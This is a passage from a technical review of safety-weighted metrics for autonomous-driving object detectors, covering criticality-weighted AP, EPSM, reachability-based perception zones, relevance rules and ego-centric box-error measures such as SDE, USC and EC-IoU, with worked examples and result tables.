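Here κ is the weight calculated from the annotations, and κ′ is the weight calculated from the detector's own estimates of position and velocity. Both measures are at most 1. Critical average precision is the area under the curve that plots one measure against the other, as in ordinary AP.

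Mixing the two kinds of weight can let an error in position hide a missed object. For example, two cars each have a true weight of 0.5. A detector misses one and reports the other as much closer than it is, with a weight of 0.9. Safety-weighted recall is then 0.9/1.0, although the detector found only one of two equally dangerous cars.

The researchers applied the model to nine detectors on nuScenes, counting only cars. Seven used lidar, and the other two, PGD and FCOS, used only cameras. The table shows the results for a matching distance of 2 m, with limits of 10 m for distance, 35 m for the passing distance and 8 seconds for time. This combination is one of those that changed the ranking most.

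| Detector | AP | AP rank | Critical AP | Critical AP rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REG1.6 | 0.874 | 1 | 0.8837 | 4 |
| SSNREG | 0.872 | 2 | 0.8912 | 1 |
| REG400 | 0.870 | 3 | 0.8839 | 2 |
| REGSEC | 0.863 | 4 | 0.8838 | 3 |
| SSN | 0.860 | 5 | 0.8691 | 6 |
| FPN | 0.857 | 6 | 0.8748 | 5 |
| SEC | 0.833 | 7 | 0.8611 | 7 |
| PGD | 0.703 | 8 | 0.7382 | 8 |
| FCOS | 0.655 | 9 | 0.7061 | 9 |

REG1.6 drops from first to fourth, but the detectors now ranked second to fourth differ by only 0.0002. SSNREG leads by a larger margin, and it overtook REG1.6 in the examples published for the other three matching distances. Critical AP is usually higher than AP because distant cars, which are hard to detect, have less weight. Critical AP was highest with limits of 25 m, 5 m and 2 seconds, which leave mostly close cars that are easy to detect. A developer who tuned the limits for the best score would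 therefore get a less demanding test.

In a follow-up, *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) tested whether the weights are useful while driving. They deleted detections with low criticality before passing the rest to a planner. They measured the effect with planning KL divergence (PKL), a score for how far detection errors shift the planner's predicted positions for the ego vehicle, where zero means no shift. For one detector, the median PKL fell from 22.7 to 9.0 and the mean from 79.0 to 43.8. For another, the mean hardly changed, from 4.10 to 4.08. The test used only ten nuScenes sequences, and the researchers chose the best cut-off on those same sequences. Because a very low cut-off deletes nothing, the best one was almost certain to look at least as good as no filter.

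Ceccarelli and Montecchi then kept every detection with high criticality, however low its confidence. This rule is closer to what a cautious engineer might want, but it made the results slightly worse (best median 27.3, best mean 81.4) because the planner had to avoid many objects that did not exist. In one scene the rule helped by restoring a bus that the ordinary confidence threshold had removed. They point out that PKL measures deviation from a reference plan, not safety, so neither experiment settles whether criticality weights prevent collisions.

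Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compared the two approaches directly. They combined safety-weighted recall and reliability-weighted precision into an F1 score and measured its rank correlation with PKL. On 894 unmodified nuScenes samples, the correlation was only 0.32. It rose to 0.60 when they deleted correct detections near the ego vehicle and kept only scenes with at most four cars. When they added phantom detections, it stayed between 0.20 and 0.27. In a comparison of two detectors in one junction scene, the criticality weights favoured the detector without phantoms in front of the car, while PKL favoured the other. Neither metric records actual collisions, so the disagreement doesn't show which one is right.

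### Severity and lane detection in one score

Two of the researchers who developed the Volk metric also worked on *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025), which criticises it on several points. The Volk metric's time and harm factors largely measure the same thing, its tracking score depends on its detection score, and RSS does not identify relevant objects well in dangerous situations. *EPSM* proposes a replacement that drops tracking, adds statistical models of injury and scores lane detection together with object detection.

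Criticality starts from time to collision (TTC), which a smooth curve converts into a value between 0 and 1:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

A TTC of 1 second gives a value of 0.99, 2.5 seconds gives 0.5 and 4 seconds gives 0.01. To cover near misses, the metric applies similar curves to the time until the object is closest and to its distance at that moment. The distance curve has its midpoint at 4.5 m. Another value covers vehicles approaching from behind. The object's criticality is the largest of these values. Pedestrians have a separate rule because they can change direction abruptly. Their criticality is 1 inside a circle whose radius is the distance they cover in 4 seconds, or 5 to 6 m at walking pace. The paper specifies no value outside the circle.

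Severity comes from regression models fitted to real accidents. For a pedestrian of age A hit at V km/h, the probability of a serious injury is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(2.9893 − 0.0013V² − 0.0286A))

A similar formula gives the probability of death. For a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, the probability of serious injury is 80% and that of death is 5%. The metric converts these probabilities into a severity between 0 and 1. If death is more likely than not, severity is at least 0.8. If only serious injury is more likely than not, severity is between 0.4 and 0.8. If neither is, Gamerdinger and colleagues assume that the pedestrian is unharmed, and severity is below 0.4. A 40-year-old hit at 30 km/h falls into this lowest band, although the formula gives a 34% probability of serious injury. For vehicle occupants, the metric uses a separate model based on relative speed and direction of impact.

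An object's weight w is its criticality c times its severity. The object safety score is

S_obj = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

The factors 16 and 4 let one dangerous miss outweigh many good detections. For this to work, w has to be zero for detected objects and the worst miss has to come first, although the paper describes the order as increasing. Suppose a detector misses one car with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.9, and finds four others with a criticality of 0.2 each. Its recall is 0.80 and its S_obj is 0.17. Without the two factors, S_obj would be 0.50.

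The score cannot fall below 1 minus the severity of the worst miss. If the only miss is the pedestrian in front of a car travelling at 30 km/h, S_obj therefore stays above 0.6, which means "good, low risk of bodywork damage" on the paper's scale.

Lane detection gets a separate score based on how far ahead the system detects the lane, how far the result deviates sideways and how fast the car would meet any oncoming traffic. A power mean then combines the object and lane scores into a value close to the lower one. For example, an object score of 0.04 and a perfect lane score give 0.16, where an ordinary average would give 0.52. The metric finally adjusts for interactions between the two tasks. If the system misplaces the lane and misses an object inside it, the score drops by up to 40%, depending on the TTC. If the missed object is elsewhere, the score rises slightly.

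In the paper's main example, the ego vehicle approaches a junction while an undetected car comes from the left. Over 28 frames, S_obj falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the gap closes, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Gamerdinger and colleagues constructed this example with a statistical sensor model instead of a neural network so that they could produce dangerous misses on purpose, and they remark that one could construct any number of similar scenes. The example confirms that the formula responds as intended, but it does not measure how often real detectors fail this way.

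The same limitation applies to their larger test, on 159 collision scenarios from the DeepAccident dataset. The simulated detector had a mean F1 of 0.97 and a mean object safety score of 0.70, with individual scores as low as 0.02. The Volk metric averaged 0.51 on the same data.

### The four designs on one scene

In this example, the ego vehicle is driving along a street at 36 km/h, and the centres of three objects are 15 m from its own. The first is a 40-year-old pedestrian walking into its path, whom it will hit in about 1.2 seconds. The second is a car parked at the roadside, which it will pass with 3 m between their centres. The third is a car behind it, driving away in the opposite direction. A detector misses one of the three objects and places perfect boxes around the other two without delay. The criticality model uses limits of 30 m, 20 m and 8 seconds, one of the settings in Ceccarelli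 and Montecchi's illustrations.

| Missed object | Recall | Volk score | Risk rank affected | Safety-weighted recall | EPSM criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.67 | 0 or 0.42 | imminent | 0.64 | unspecified |
| Parked car | 0.67 | 0.83 | potential | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Car driving away | 0.67 | 0.83 | other | 0.73 | about 0 |

The Volk score depends on whether a pedestrian hit at 36 km/h counts as seriously injured or killed, and on the assumption that the gap to the parked car exceeds the sideways RSS distance. Under these conditions, the Volk metric and Risk Ranked Recall both clearly separate the pedestrian from the parked car.

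The object criticality model gives the parked car almost exactly the same weight as the pedestrian, close to 1. The vehicle will soon pass close to the parked car, so the car's path and time values are both above 0.96, and the combining formula raises its weight further. Tightening the limits to 25 m, 5 m and 2 seconds lowers that weight only to 0.93. A street lined with parked cars would contain many objects with nearly the maximum weight, so missing a pedestrian could have little effect on the total, much as in ordinary recall. Multiplying the three values would avoid this, but then an object with a zero for any of them would not count at all.

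EPSM has a similar problem with parked cars, because passing one at a distance of 3 m is enough for a criticality of 0.99. The pedestrian is outside the 5 to 6 m circle. If the formula for cars applied to the pedestrian, criticality would be 0.98, but the probability of serious injury under the injury model is 46%, just below the threshold. Missing the pedestrian would then give an object safety score of about 0.70.

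If the detector found all three objects but also reported a phantom object, Risk Ranked Recall and EPSM's object score would not change. The Volk score would fall to 0.83 wherever the phantom was. Only the criticality model would penalise a phantom in the lane more than one far off to the side.

### Hand-chosen weights and cut-offs

The main objection to all these metrics is that their designers chose the weights and cut-offs by hand, and that these choices can decide which detector ranks first. The only published sensitivity results among the four support this objection. Ceccarelli and Montecchi tried 1,500 settings, many of which gave a different ranking from AP. Gamerdinger and colleagues say they based EPSM's parameters on large ablation studies, which test the effect of changing each part, but they don't report the results. Volk and colleagues say they got the factors 0.75 and 0.5 by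 dividing the range from 0 to 1 into levels, but they offer no evidence that a serious injury should be penalised exactly twice as heavily as a minor one.

The choices matter much less when detectors differ widely in average precision (AP). With a matching distance of 0.5 m, the two camera-only detectors came last under all 1,500 settings, with APs of 0.12 and 0.17, compared with at least 0.68 for the lidar detectors.

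It also helps to separate numbers that engineers can measure from numbers that express a preference. Engineers can test braking strength, computing delay and the injury curves on a vehicle or fit them to accident records, so they can show that a value is wrong. No such test exists for the factor of 16 for the worst miss, or for the weight given to a near car relative to a fast one. Scores based on the braking that an error would require are meant to avoid some of these preferences by measuring danger in physical units.

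Ceccarelli and Montecchi recommend deriving the limits from the requirements of the intended application. Westhofen and colleagues take a similar approach in their review of criticality metrics, listing each application's requirements before judging which metrics suit it. Deriving limits this way makes them easier to defend, but two teams could still derive different limits from the same requirements. Labelled data might narrow the range. Gamerdinger and colleagues describe their 2026 dataset as the first with labels for perception criticality that account for object motion. Researchers could tune weights against such labels, although the labels also follow rules that people chose.

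Reporting each rank separately, as Bansal and colleagues do, removes the need to decide how many distant cars are worth one pedestrian, but it still requires boundaries between ranks. At 36 km/h on a dry road, the ego vehicle takes 1.5 seconds to stop, and at constant speed it would cover 15 m in that time. On a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, it takes 3.6 seconds to stop and the distance grows to 36 m, which would make many more objects ahead count as imminent. The boundary depends on the braking rate, but anyone can check that rate.

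Scoring each rank separately may also leave no clear winner. If one detector finds 99% of imminent objects and 90% of potential ones, and another finds 98% and 97%, readers still have to choose between them. That choice is at least visible, whereas in a single score it is hidden in the formula. The top rank will also often contain few objects, or none, as in the Waymo sequences that Bansal and colleagues used. With 20 imminent objects, a single miss lowers recall by five percentage points.

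A team that needs a single score can fix the parameters before it sees any results, then repeat the ranking over the whole range of defensible values. It can claim that one detector is safer only if the order holds across most of that range. By this standard, the published results support ranking lidar detectors above camera-only detectors at a strict matching distance, but they do not support a firm order among the leading lidar detectors.

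## Which missed objects can be shown not to matter?

Graded danger scores require someone to decide how much a distant parked car should count. Some researchers avoid this by working out which objects cannot be part of a collision within a stated time, given limits on how road users can move. They draw a zone around the ego vehicle and count misses only inside it. Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, call such a zone complete if it contains every dangerous object and sound if every object in it is dangerous. An unsound zone makes the test stricter than necessary, but an incomplete one leaves out misses that could kill someone, so Topan and colleagues require completeness and accept some loss of soundness.

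### How far can a car and a pedestrian move in two seconds?

A car driving at a constant velocity of 10 m/s (36 km/h) moves 20 m ahead in two seconds. If it can accelerate at up to 4 m/s² in any direction, then accelerating, braking or swerving can shift that position by at most 8 m, according to the formula Risk Ranked Recall uses, ½at². The car's reachable set at two seconds is therefore a disc with a radius of 8 m, centred 20 m ahead.

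A standing pedestrian can accelerate at 2 m/s² up to a running speed of 3 m/s. They reach that speed after 1.5 seconds, having covered 2.25 m, and cover another 1.5 m in the next half second. Their reachable set over two seconds is a disc with a radius of 3.75 m.

In two seconds, the car's centre can move 28 m forward and the pedestrian can move 3.75 m towards it. Half the car's length and half the pedestrian's width add about 2.5 m, which brings the total to 34.3 m. The car cannot hit any pedestrian in that time who starts further ahead than this.

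But this doesn't make it safe to miss them for two seconds. If the pedestrian is standing in the lane 35 m ahead and the car keeps its speed, the gap shrinks to about 12.5 m in that time. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 17.5 m to stop. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes such states for a mobile robot, where no collision has happened yet but neither full braking nor full steering can prevent one. The zone's time limit must therefore be at least long enough for the car to react and stop.

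### A pursuit game solved backwards

The discs above also include movements that no car can make, such as sliding sideways. Topan and colleagues instead use a model of how cars steer and calculate the zone with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022) describes the usual form of this method, which solves a game between two vehicles. The ego vehicle tries to avoid a collision, and the contender may use any strategy to cause one. A situation is dangerous if the ego vehicle has no strategy guaranteed to avoid a collision.

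A program solves the game backwards. It starts from all situations in which the two vehicles already overlap, finds those that could lead there one short time step later, and repeats this until it has covered the whole time limit. For each situation z, it stores a value V, the smallest gap the two vehicles could reach. A negative V means they could collide, so the zone consists of all situations where V is negative.

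Topan and colleagues changed the game so that both vehicles seek the collision. A vehicle with a wrong picture of its surroundings may happen to steer towards the very object it has misjudged. V then follows the equation

∂V/∂t + min{0, min over u_E and u_C of ∇V · f(z, u_E, u_C)} = 0

where u_E and u_C are the steering and acceleration of the ego vehicle and the contender, and f describes how the situation changes under them. The inner minimum picks the controls that close the gap fastest. The outer one makes V keep the smallest gap reached at any time, even if the vehicles separate again.

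Five numbers describe a situation: two for the contender's relative position, one for its relative heading and two for the speeds. Calculating V on a grid of 7.2 million points took 228 seconds. The program stores these values, and looking up an object then takes 4.5 milliseconds.

The published zone applies to phantom vehicles and is used to test the requirement that none may force the ego vehicle to brake harder than 3.5 m/s² after a 0.5-second delay. If a phantom is outside the zone, the ego vehicle can avoid it by braking at that rate, however it steers, so it does not need to brake harder. On nuScenes recordings, 35 of a detector's 4,644 phantoms were inside the zone, compared with 305 inside a circle based on the stopping distance. Thirteen of the 35 were outside the circle, so the zone also covers some areas outside it.

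The researchers leave missed objects to future work, although they expect the method to cover them. The zone would mean something different for a missed object, because a vehicle that hasn't detected an object may not brake for it at all. If the object is outside the zone, the vehicle still has time to detect it and brake.

### Using the planned manoeuvre

The zone becomes very large over long time limits because the ego vehicle may steer anywhere. In a follow-up, *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, Topan, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the fact that a vehicle usually knows its next manoeuvre. For each possible collision time, they calculate the situations in which the two vehicles could collide at that time and the ego vehicle could still finish the manoeuvre in the time remaining. They exclude situations in which it could not finish, because it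 would not have been performing that manoeuvre. The zone is the union of the remaining situations over all collision times.

The zone shrank to 30% of its original volume for a lane change and to 24% for a 90-degree turn. This volume covers speeds and headings as well as positions. Topan and colleagues then simulated 22,944 trials in which a contender tried to hit the ego vehicle. No collision started outside the lane-change zone, but 0.2% of the turning trials ended in an unpredicted collision. They attribute these collisions to the coarse grid and calculate that a margin of 1.34 m would have covered them all.

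These trials used the same model of vehicle motion as the zone calculation, so they test the calculation but not the model. The smaller zone also stops being valid if the ego vehicle abandons its manoeuvre, for example by swerving back out of a lane change.

### Keeping the car in its lane

A map can also shrink the zone. Lyssenko's first relevance metric for pedestrians, from 2021, used only distance. In *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2022) compared reachable sets with the output of a camera-based detector. They assumed that the ego vehicle stays in its lane and used the lane map to limit where it can go. They defined time to collision as the earliest moment at which the reachable sets of the vehicle and the pedestrian touch.

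In the two-second example, a pedestrian 20 m ahead and 10 m to the side of the car's path counts as dangerous because the two discs overlap. But if the car keeps to a lane 3.5 m wide, it stays within 1.75 m of the lane's centre, and the pedestrian can get no closer to that centre than about 6 m, so a miss at this moment would not count.

The method also assumes that the ego vehicle keeps its speed. A car that is barely moving has a tiny reachable set, so a pedestrian right in front of it can appear to be in no danger, even though the car may accelerate at any moment. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds distance back in. It gives each pedestrian a criticality κ between 0 and 1, with a two-thirds weight on time to collision and a one-third weight on distance.

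They used κ to train detectors rather than to score them. A common training method, focal loss, reduces the weight of objects that a network already recognises with confidence. The new version makes this reduction smaller for critical pedestrians:

loss = −α × (1 − p)^(2 − κ) × log p

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class and α is a constant. For a pedestrian with p = 0.9, raising κ from 0 to 1 makes the loss ten times as large.

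The table shows results on nuScenes. A pedestrian counts as critical if the time to collision is below 1.7 seconds and the distance is below 20 m.

| Detector | Training loss | Recall, critical pedestrians | Precision, all pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | ordinary focal loss | 0.881 | 0.782 |
| RetinaNet | time and distance | 0.906 | 0.778 |
| RetinaNet | time only | 0.918 | 0.741 |
| RetinaNet | distance only | 0.906 | 0.721 |
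| FCOS | ordinary focal loss | 0.918 | 0.316 |
| FCOS | time and distance | 0.950 | 0.322 |
| FCOS | time only | 0.925 | 0.315 |
| FCOS | distance only | 0.950 | 0.291 |

Only 159 pedestrians were critical, so the combined loss found about four more of them with RetinaNet and five more with FCOS. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs. Distance alone gave the same recall as the combination, but with more false boxes. Lyssenko and colleagues conclude that distance may be a reasonable substitute during training, depending on the detector. Distance is still not enough to decide which misses to excuse, because missing even one distant, fast-moving object matters.

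### Finding critical misses without annotations

All these zones require annotated objects, which a vehicle on the road doesn't have. In *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024) propose c-flow, a check for this case. It uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame. If a detector has followed a pedestrian and then stops reporting them, c-flow helps judge whether the pedestrian is really gone.

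The program takes the median sideways flow inside the pedestrian's box over the last few frames and fits a straight line to it. Smooth motion stays close to the line, while a sudden jump, perhaps because the pedestrian has stepped behind a car, produces a large error ε. The score is

c-flow = sigmoid(Δd / ε)

where Δd is the change in the box's diagonal between the last two frames and the sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A score near 0 points to a miss. The formula is incomplete as published, because the errors around an ordinary fitted line add up to zero and a sigmoid falls below 0.5 only for negative numbers. The result must depend on how the researchers normalised Δd and ε, which the paper doesn't explain.

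They tested c-flow on 142 pedestrian tracks that they had selected using their reachable sets. A threshold of 0.3 flagged every miss with a time to collision of up to 1 second and 94% of those between 1 and 2 seconds. It wrongly flagged at most 2% of the correct detections in these ranges. However, the program used annotated boxes for the misses and the detector's own boxes for the hits, which may have made the two easier to tell apart.

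Without annotations, the program extrapolates the missing box from earlier detections. It then flagged about 97% of the misses it had flagged with annotations. The comparison covers only misses, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the extrapolated boxes would cause. The program needs at least two detections in the previous five frames, so it cannot flag a pedestrian whom the detector has never found.

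### Objects that limit what the vehicle may do

An object can matter even if the ego vehicle would not collide with it. In *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, Mori, Storms and Peters (2023) call an object irrelevant if it does not limit the ego vehicle's safe actions, even in the worst case for every uncertainty. For example, a car approaching from behind in the next lane is relevant if the ego vehicle would have to give way to it when changing lanes.

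Their method, written for motorways, is based on what German traffic law requires of the ego vehicle. During its reaction time, the ego vehicle may do anything physically possible. After that, it must drive lawfully, and the researchers assume only a guaranteed minimum of braking and acceleration. Throughout, the other road user may accelerate in any direction, up to a fixed limit.

Mori and colleagues don't use a lane map because they consider accurate road information too costly to obtain. Their program uses only the sideways motion of the vehicle and the object, and whether each is moving towards or away from the other. It then tests every kind of scenario that fits, such as merging or having to stop, and keeps the object if it would matter in any of them.

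### Testing a relevance rule

In *SURE-Val*, Storms, Mori and Peters (2023) extended their rule to cities. They also argue that nobody had properly tested earlier rules of this kind. Some papers show a few selected scenes and argue that the result looks plausible, while others don't test their rules at all. Tests that use a planner in a simulator can give wrong results because of the planner's own errors. Most tests only compare rankings, so they provide no standard for deciding whether a rule passes or fails.

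Their alternative is based on the premise that removing an irrelevant object should not change how a person drives. Driving simulators could test this directly but would be expensive, so the researchers used a neural network trained on recorded human driving to predict trajectories. They ran it ten times on nuScenes with every object present and ten times with the "irrelevant" objects removed. They then used a statistical test to check whether the distribution of prediction errors, which averaged about 1 m, differed between the two conditions.

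The researchers wrote two bad rules to check whether the test would reject them. One removes every object, and the other removes all vehicles within 2 m of the line straight ahead of the ego vehicle. The test rejected both, with average p-values below 0.005, even though the second rule removes only 5% of the objects. The researchers' own rule removes 10%, but the errors changed no more than they did between repeated runs on the same input.

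This is useful evidence against a rule that is wrong in many scenes. But the test compares errors over the whole dataset, so it has the same weakness as average precision. A rule that drops one crucial cyclist in a thousand scenes would hardly change the distribution. Storms and colleagues say it is unclear how small a fault the test can detect, and call for data with more unusual and dangerous situations.

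### How much can a rule safely leave out?

The urban rule keeps 90% of the objects, so it barely reduces what a detector has to find. Worst-case assumptions tend to have this effect. On a two-lane road, the sides of two cars passing each other may be only 1.7 m apart. An oncoming car that accelerates sideways at just 1 m/s² closes that gap in 1.8 seconds. A complete zone must therefore include almost every oncoming car nearby, although nearly all of them pass harmlessly.

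| Zone or rule | Assumed of the ego vehicle | Assumed of the other road user |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi zone for phantoms | steers freely and brakes at 3.5 m/s² after 0.5 seconds | may seek a collision, within limits on speed, acceleration and steering |
| Zone for a planned manoeuvre | completes the manoeuvre | may seek a collision, within similar limits |
| Lane-bound reachable set | keeps its lane and speed | may walk anywhere the motion model allows |
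| *SURE-Val* rule | drives lawfully after its reaction time | may accelerate in any direction up to a limit |

All four restrict the ego vehicle more than the other road user. This is easier to defend, because a developer can check how the ego vehicle behaves but has no control over other people. Some of the methods that Topan and colleagues review also assume that others keep their lanes or brake when they should, which makes the zone much smaller. The smaller zone would exclude the oncoming car and any car that should be waiting at a red light. A miss would then go uncounted even when the other driver is drunk, distracted or asleep.

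Even a worst-case zone is sure to include every object that matters only if other road users stay within the limits it assumes. In their 2022 calculation, Topan and colleagues assume that the other road user brakes at no more than 4.5 m/s². At that rate, a car driving ahead at 20 m/s takes 44 m to stop. If its driver brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m, so a zone based on the assumed limit is up to 19 m too short. Raising the limit fixes this but adds more harmless objects to the zone.

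Developers could calculate both a worst-case zone and a smaller zone that assumes lawful behaviour. Missed objects between the two boundaries would form a separate group, because they could lead to harm only if someone broke a rule.

### Later detection, hidden objects and third parties

Each of these calculations covers a single moment. An object outside the zone is harmless for now, but the detector must find it by the time the object enters. The reaction time has to include any delay in confirming the object. A tracker that waits for four detections in a row, at ten frames per second, uses up 0.3 seconds of the 0.5-second reaction time that Topan and colleagues allow. A one-frame miss inside the zone may do no harm if the tracker can keep track of the object through that frame.

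Topan and colleagues exclude hidden objects and expect a separate part of the system to report which space is free. The nuScenes annotations also leave out objects that no lidar or radar point has hit, so a child completely hidden behind a van may not be in the ground truth, and no metric could then count the child as missed. The van may be outside the zone because it is parked, even though a careful driver would slow down because of what it might hide. A planner can account for hidden road users. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) does this with reachable sets, using limits on the road users' motion that depend on where the vehicle is meant to operate.

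The zones are also computed for only two parties at a time. Topan and colleagues argue that this is safe because a third vehicle can only get in the contender's way and never help it reach the ego vehicle. That holds for a collision with the missed object itself, but a missed object can also matter by causing another vehicle to hit the ego vehicle. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in the opposite lane whom the ego vehicle could never hit, and an oncoming car swerves around the pedestrian into the ego vehicle's path. The ego vehicle has detected that car and could have left room for a swerve, but a planner that expects other cars to stay in their lanes would not have.

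A third object can also change where the ego vehicle has to drive. If a parked van blocks its lane, the ego vehicle must pull into the opposite lane to pass, and stopping there would not be safe. Storms and colleagues calculated that an oncoming car matters in this case at distances of up to several hundred metres, well beyond the range that datasets usually annotate. They left the scenario out of the rule they tested, partly because nuScenes doesn't record whether the driver intends to pass.

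## Which errors of position and shape are dangerous?

When a detector finds an object but misplaces it, the danger depends partly on the direction of the error. Suppose a vehicle occupies the road from 8 m to 12 m ahead. One detector places its box 1 m too near, from 7 m to 11 m, and another places it 1 m too far, from 9 m to 13 m. In both cases, the box and the vehicle share 3 m of the 5 m they cover together, so IoU is 0.6, and the translation error in NDS is 1 m. But a planner that uses the first box stops the car a metre early, while one that uses the second treats 9 m of road as free when only 8 m is.

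### Distance to the nearest surface

Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021) compare surfaces instead of volumes in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*. They draw one line through the ego vehicle along its heading and another at right angles to it. An object's lateral distance is the shortest distance from its surface to the first line, and its longitudinal distance is the shortest distance to the second. Subtracting the predicted distance from the true one gives an error in each direction. Support Distance Error (SDE) is the larger of the two absolute errors.

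In the example, the longitudinal error is 8 − 7 = +1 m for the near box and 8 − 9 = −1 m for the far one. A positive error means the box protrudes towards the ego vehicle, and a negative one means it leaves part of the object uncovered. SDE drops the sign, so it is 1 m for both boxes. Deng and colleagues count protruding boxes as errors because they can make the vehicle brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision. But a developer needs the sign to measure how often the detector overstates the free road.

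SDE can also be computed for a time a few seconds ahead. The program moves the predicted box along with the object's true motion and measures its distance from where the ego vehicle will be at that time. An error on the side of a crossing car may be harmless now but matter once the ego vehicle reaches the crossing.

To compare SDE with IoU, the researchers looked for near-collisions in the Waymo Open Dataset, which they defined as an object overlapping a box around the ego vehicle enlarged by 80%. In some cases both the object's true shape and the detector's box overlapped the enlarged box, and in others only one did. Mean IoU was almost the same in the two groups (0.903 and 0.904), but mean SDE was 11.4 cm when both overlapped and 16.2 cm when only one did. This test favours SDE, because whether two shapes overlap depends directly on where their surfaces are. It shows that IoU can be high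 despite errors in those surfaces, but not that SDE predicts real crashes.

Part of the error comes from representing objects as boxes. Cars have rounded corners, so even the annotated boxes had a mean SDE of 5.9 cm for objects within 5 m, compared with 10.7 cm for the detector's boxes. Fitting a polygon to each object instead reduced the detector's error to 6.3 cm.

### Full coverage from the driver's view

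In *USC*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) start from the requirement that the predicted box completely cover the real object as seen from the ego vehicle. They call this Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC) and check it in two views.

The first is the camera view. The program projects the corners of the predicted and true boxes onto an image and draws an upright rectangle around each projection. It then calculates what share of the true rectangle the predicted one covers. Enlarging the predicted rectangle does not lower this share.

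Coverage in the image is not enough, because a box that is too far away can still cover the object if it is also too big. The second view, from above, therefore compares distances. For the closest point of each box and for its left-most and right-most corners as seen from the ego vehicle, the program calculates

min(1, true distance / predicted distance)

and takes the geometric mean of the three values. This ratio is 1 if all three points of the predicted box are at least as near as the true ones. The USC score is the coverage multiplied by the ratio. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, print the formula with "max" instead of "min". That must be a mistake, because it would give every box that is too far away a perfect ratio, contrary to their own description.

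If the vehicle in the example is 2 m wide and the camera is level with some part of it, the near box has a USC score of 1. The near face of the far box is at 9 m instead of 8 m, so it looks 8/9 as wide and as tall and covers 79% of the vehicle's image. Together with the distance ratio of 0.89, this gives a USC score of 0.70.

USC applies only to detections that the program has already matched to an object. To include misses and phantoms, the researchers average USC over matched pairs and classes and combine the result, mAUSC, with the nuScenes score:

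NDS-USC = ½ × (NDS + mAUSC)

### Giving the near side more weight

USC cannot tell a perfect box from one that is 2 m too near. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, propose a graded alternative, ego-centric intersection over union. It gives every point of the true object the weight

(distance of the object's centre / distance of the point)^α

so that the near side counts for more. The exponent α sets how much more, and an α of 0 gives ordinary IoU. The score is

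EC-IoU = weighted overlap / (weighted area of the object + area of the box outside the object)

With α = 2, the weight in the example is 1.56 at the vehicle's near end and 0.69 at its far end. Along one dimension, the weighted length between two distances a and b is the integral of 100/x², or 100 × (1/a − 1/b):

- The whole vehicle, from 8 m to 12 m, has a weighted length of 4.17.
- The overlap with the near box, from 8 m to 11 m, has a weighted length of 3.41.
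- The overlap with the far box, from 9 m to 12 m, has a weighted length of 2.78.

Each box also extends 1 m beyond the vehicle, so the denominator is 5.17. EC-IoU is therefore 3.41/5.17 = 0.66 for the near box and 2.78/5.17 = 0.54 for the far one.

The integral has no simple solution in two dimensions, so Liao and colleagues approximate it by multiplying the area by the geometric mean of the weights at its corners. This approximation takes about as long to compute as ordinary IoU.

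The weights become more equal with distance. If the same vehicle is 50 m ahead, the two scores are 0.61 and 0.59. Liao and colleagues intend this, since a metre matters less at that range. But a vehicle at motorway speed has to react to objects far ahead, and EC-IoU hardly penalises overstating the distance to them.

### What changes for real detectors

On KITTI, Liao and colleagues replaced IoU with EC-IoU in the matching rule and compared two camera-based detectors. For cars, PGD had the higher ordinary AP (12.8% against 12.0% for SMOKE), but SMOKE had the higher AP with EC-IoU (16.8% against 14.5%). On nuScenes, they measured IoU and EC-IoU for four detectors. The two were similar for cars, but for trucks, IoU was between 0.68 and 0.75 while EC-IoU was between 0.53 and 0.67. The researchers suspect that a truck's size makes it hard to cover properly from the ego vehicle's side.

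The 2026 study compares nine detectors on nuScenes, four using cameras, four using lidar and one using both. Camera-based detectors did relatively better on USC than on IoU or translation error, because USC does not penalise boxes that are somewhat too large or too near. PGD and BEVFusion, which are strong on the usual scores, did less well on USC. Some of the advantages in mAP and NDS shrank in NDS-USC. Liao and colleagues publish these results only as a chart, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

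They then tested whether training with EC-IoU improves a detector. They trained PGD and PETR, another camera-based detector, for 12 passes through the data and continued for six more with either the original loss or one based on EC-IoU. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Detector | Loss in the last six passes | EC-IoU | Translation error | NDS-USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | original | 0.397 | 0.626 m | 64.19 |
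| PGD | EC-IoU, α = 2 | 0.408 | 0.592 m | 65.28 |
| PGD | EC-IoU, α = 4 | 0.405 | 0.619 m | 65.36 |
| PETR | original | 0.360 | 0.660 m | 64.10 |
| PETR | EC-IoU, α = 2 | 0.363 | 0.653 m | 64.68 |
| PETR | EC-IoU, α = 4 | 0.365 | 0.651 m | 64.79 |

All the changes are improvements, and the translation error also falls, so the detectors did not improve simply by moving every box closer. But the gains are small. The accuracy of PETR's boxes improved by less than 1 cm on average, and the paper does not report how much results varied between runs. Liao and colleagues also report fewer collisions for an end-to-end driving system trained this way.

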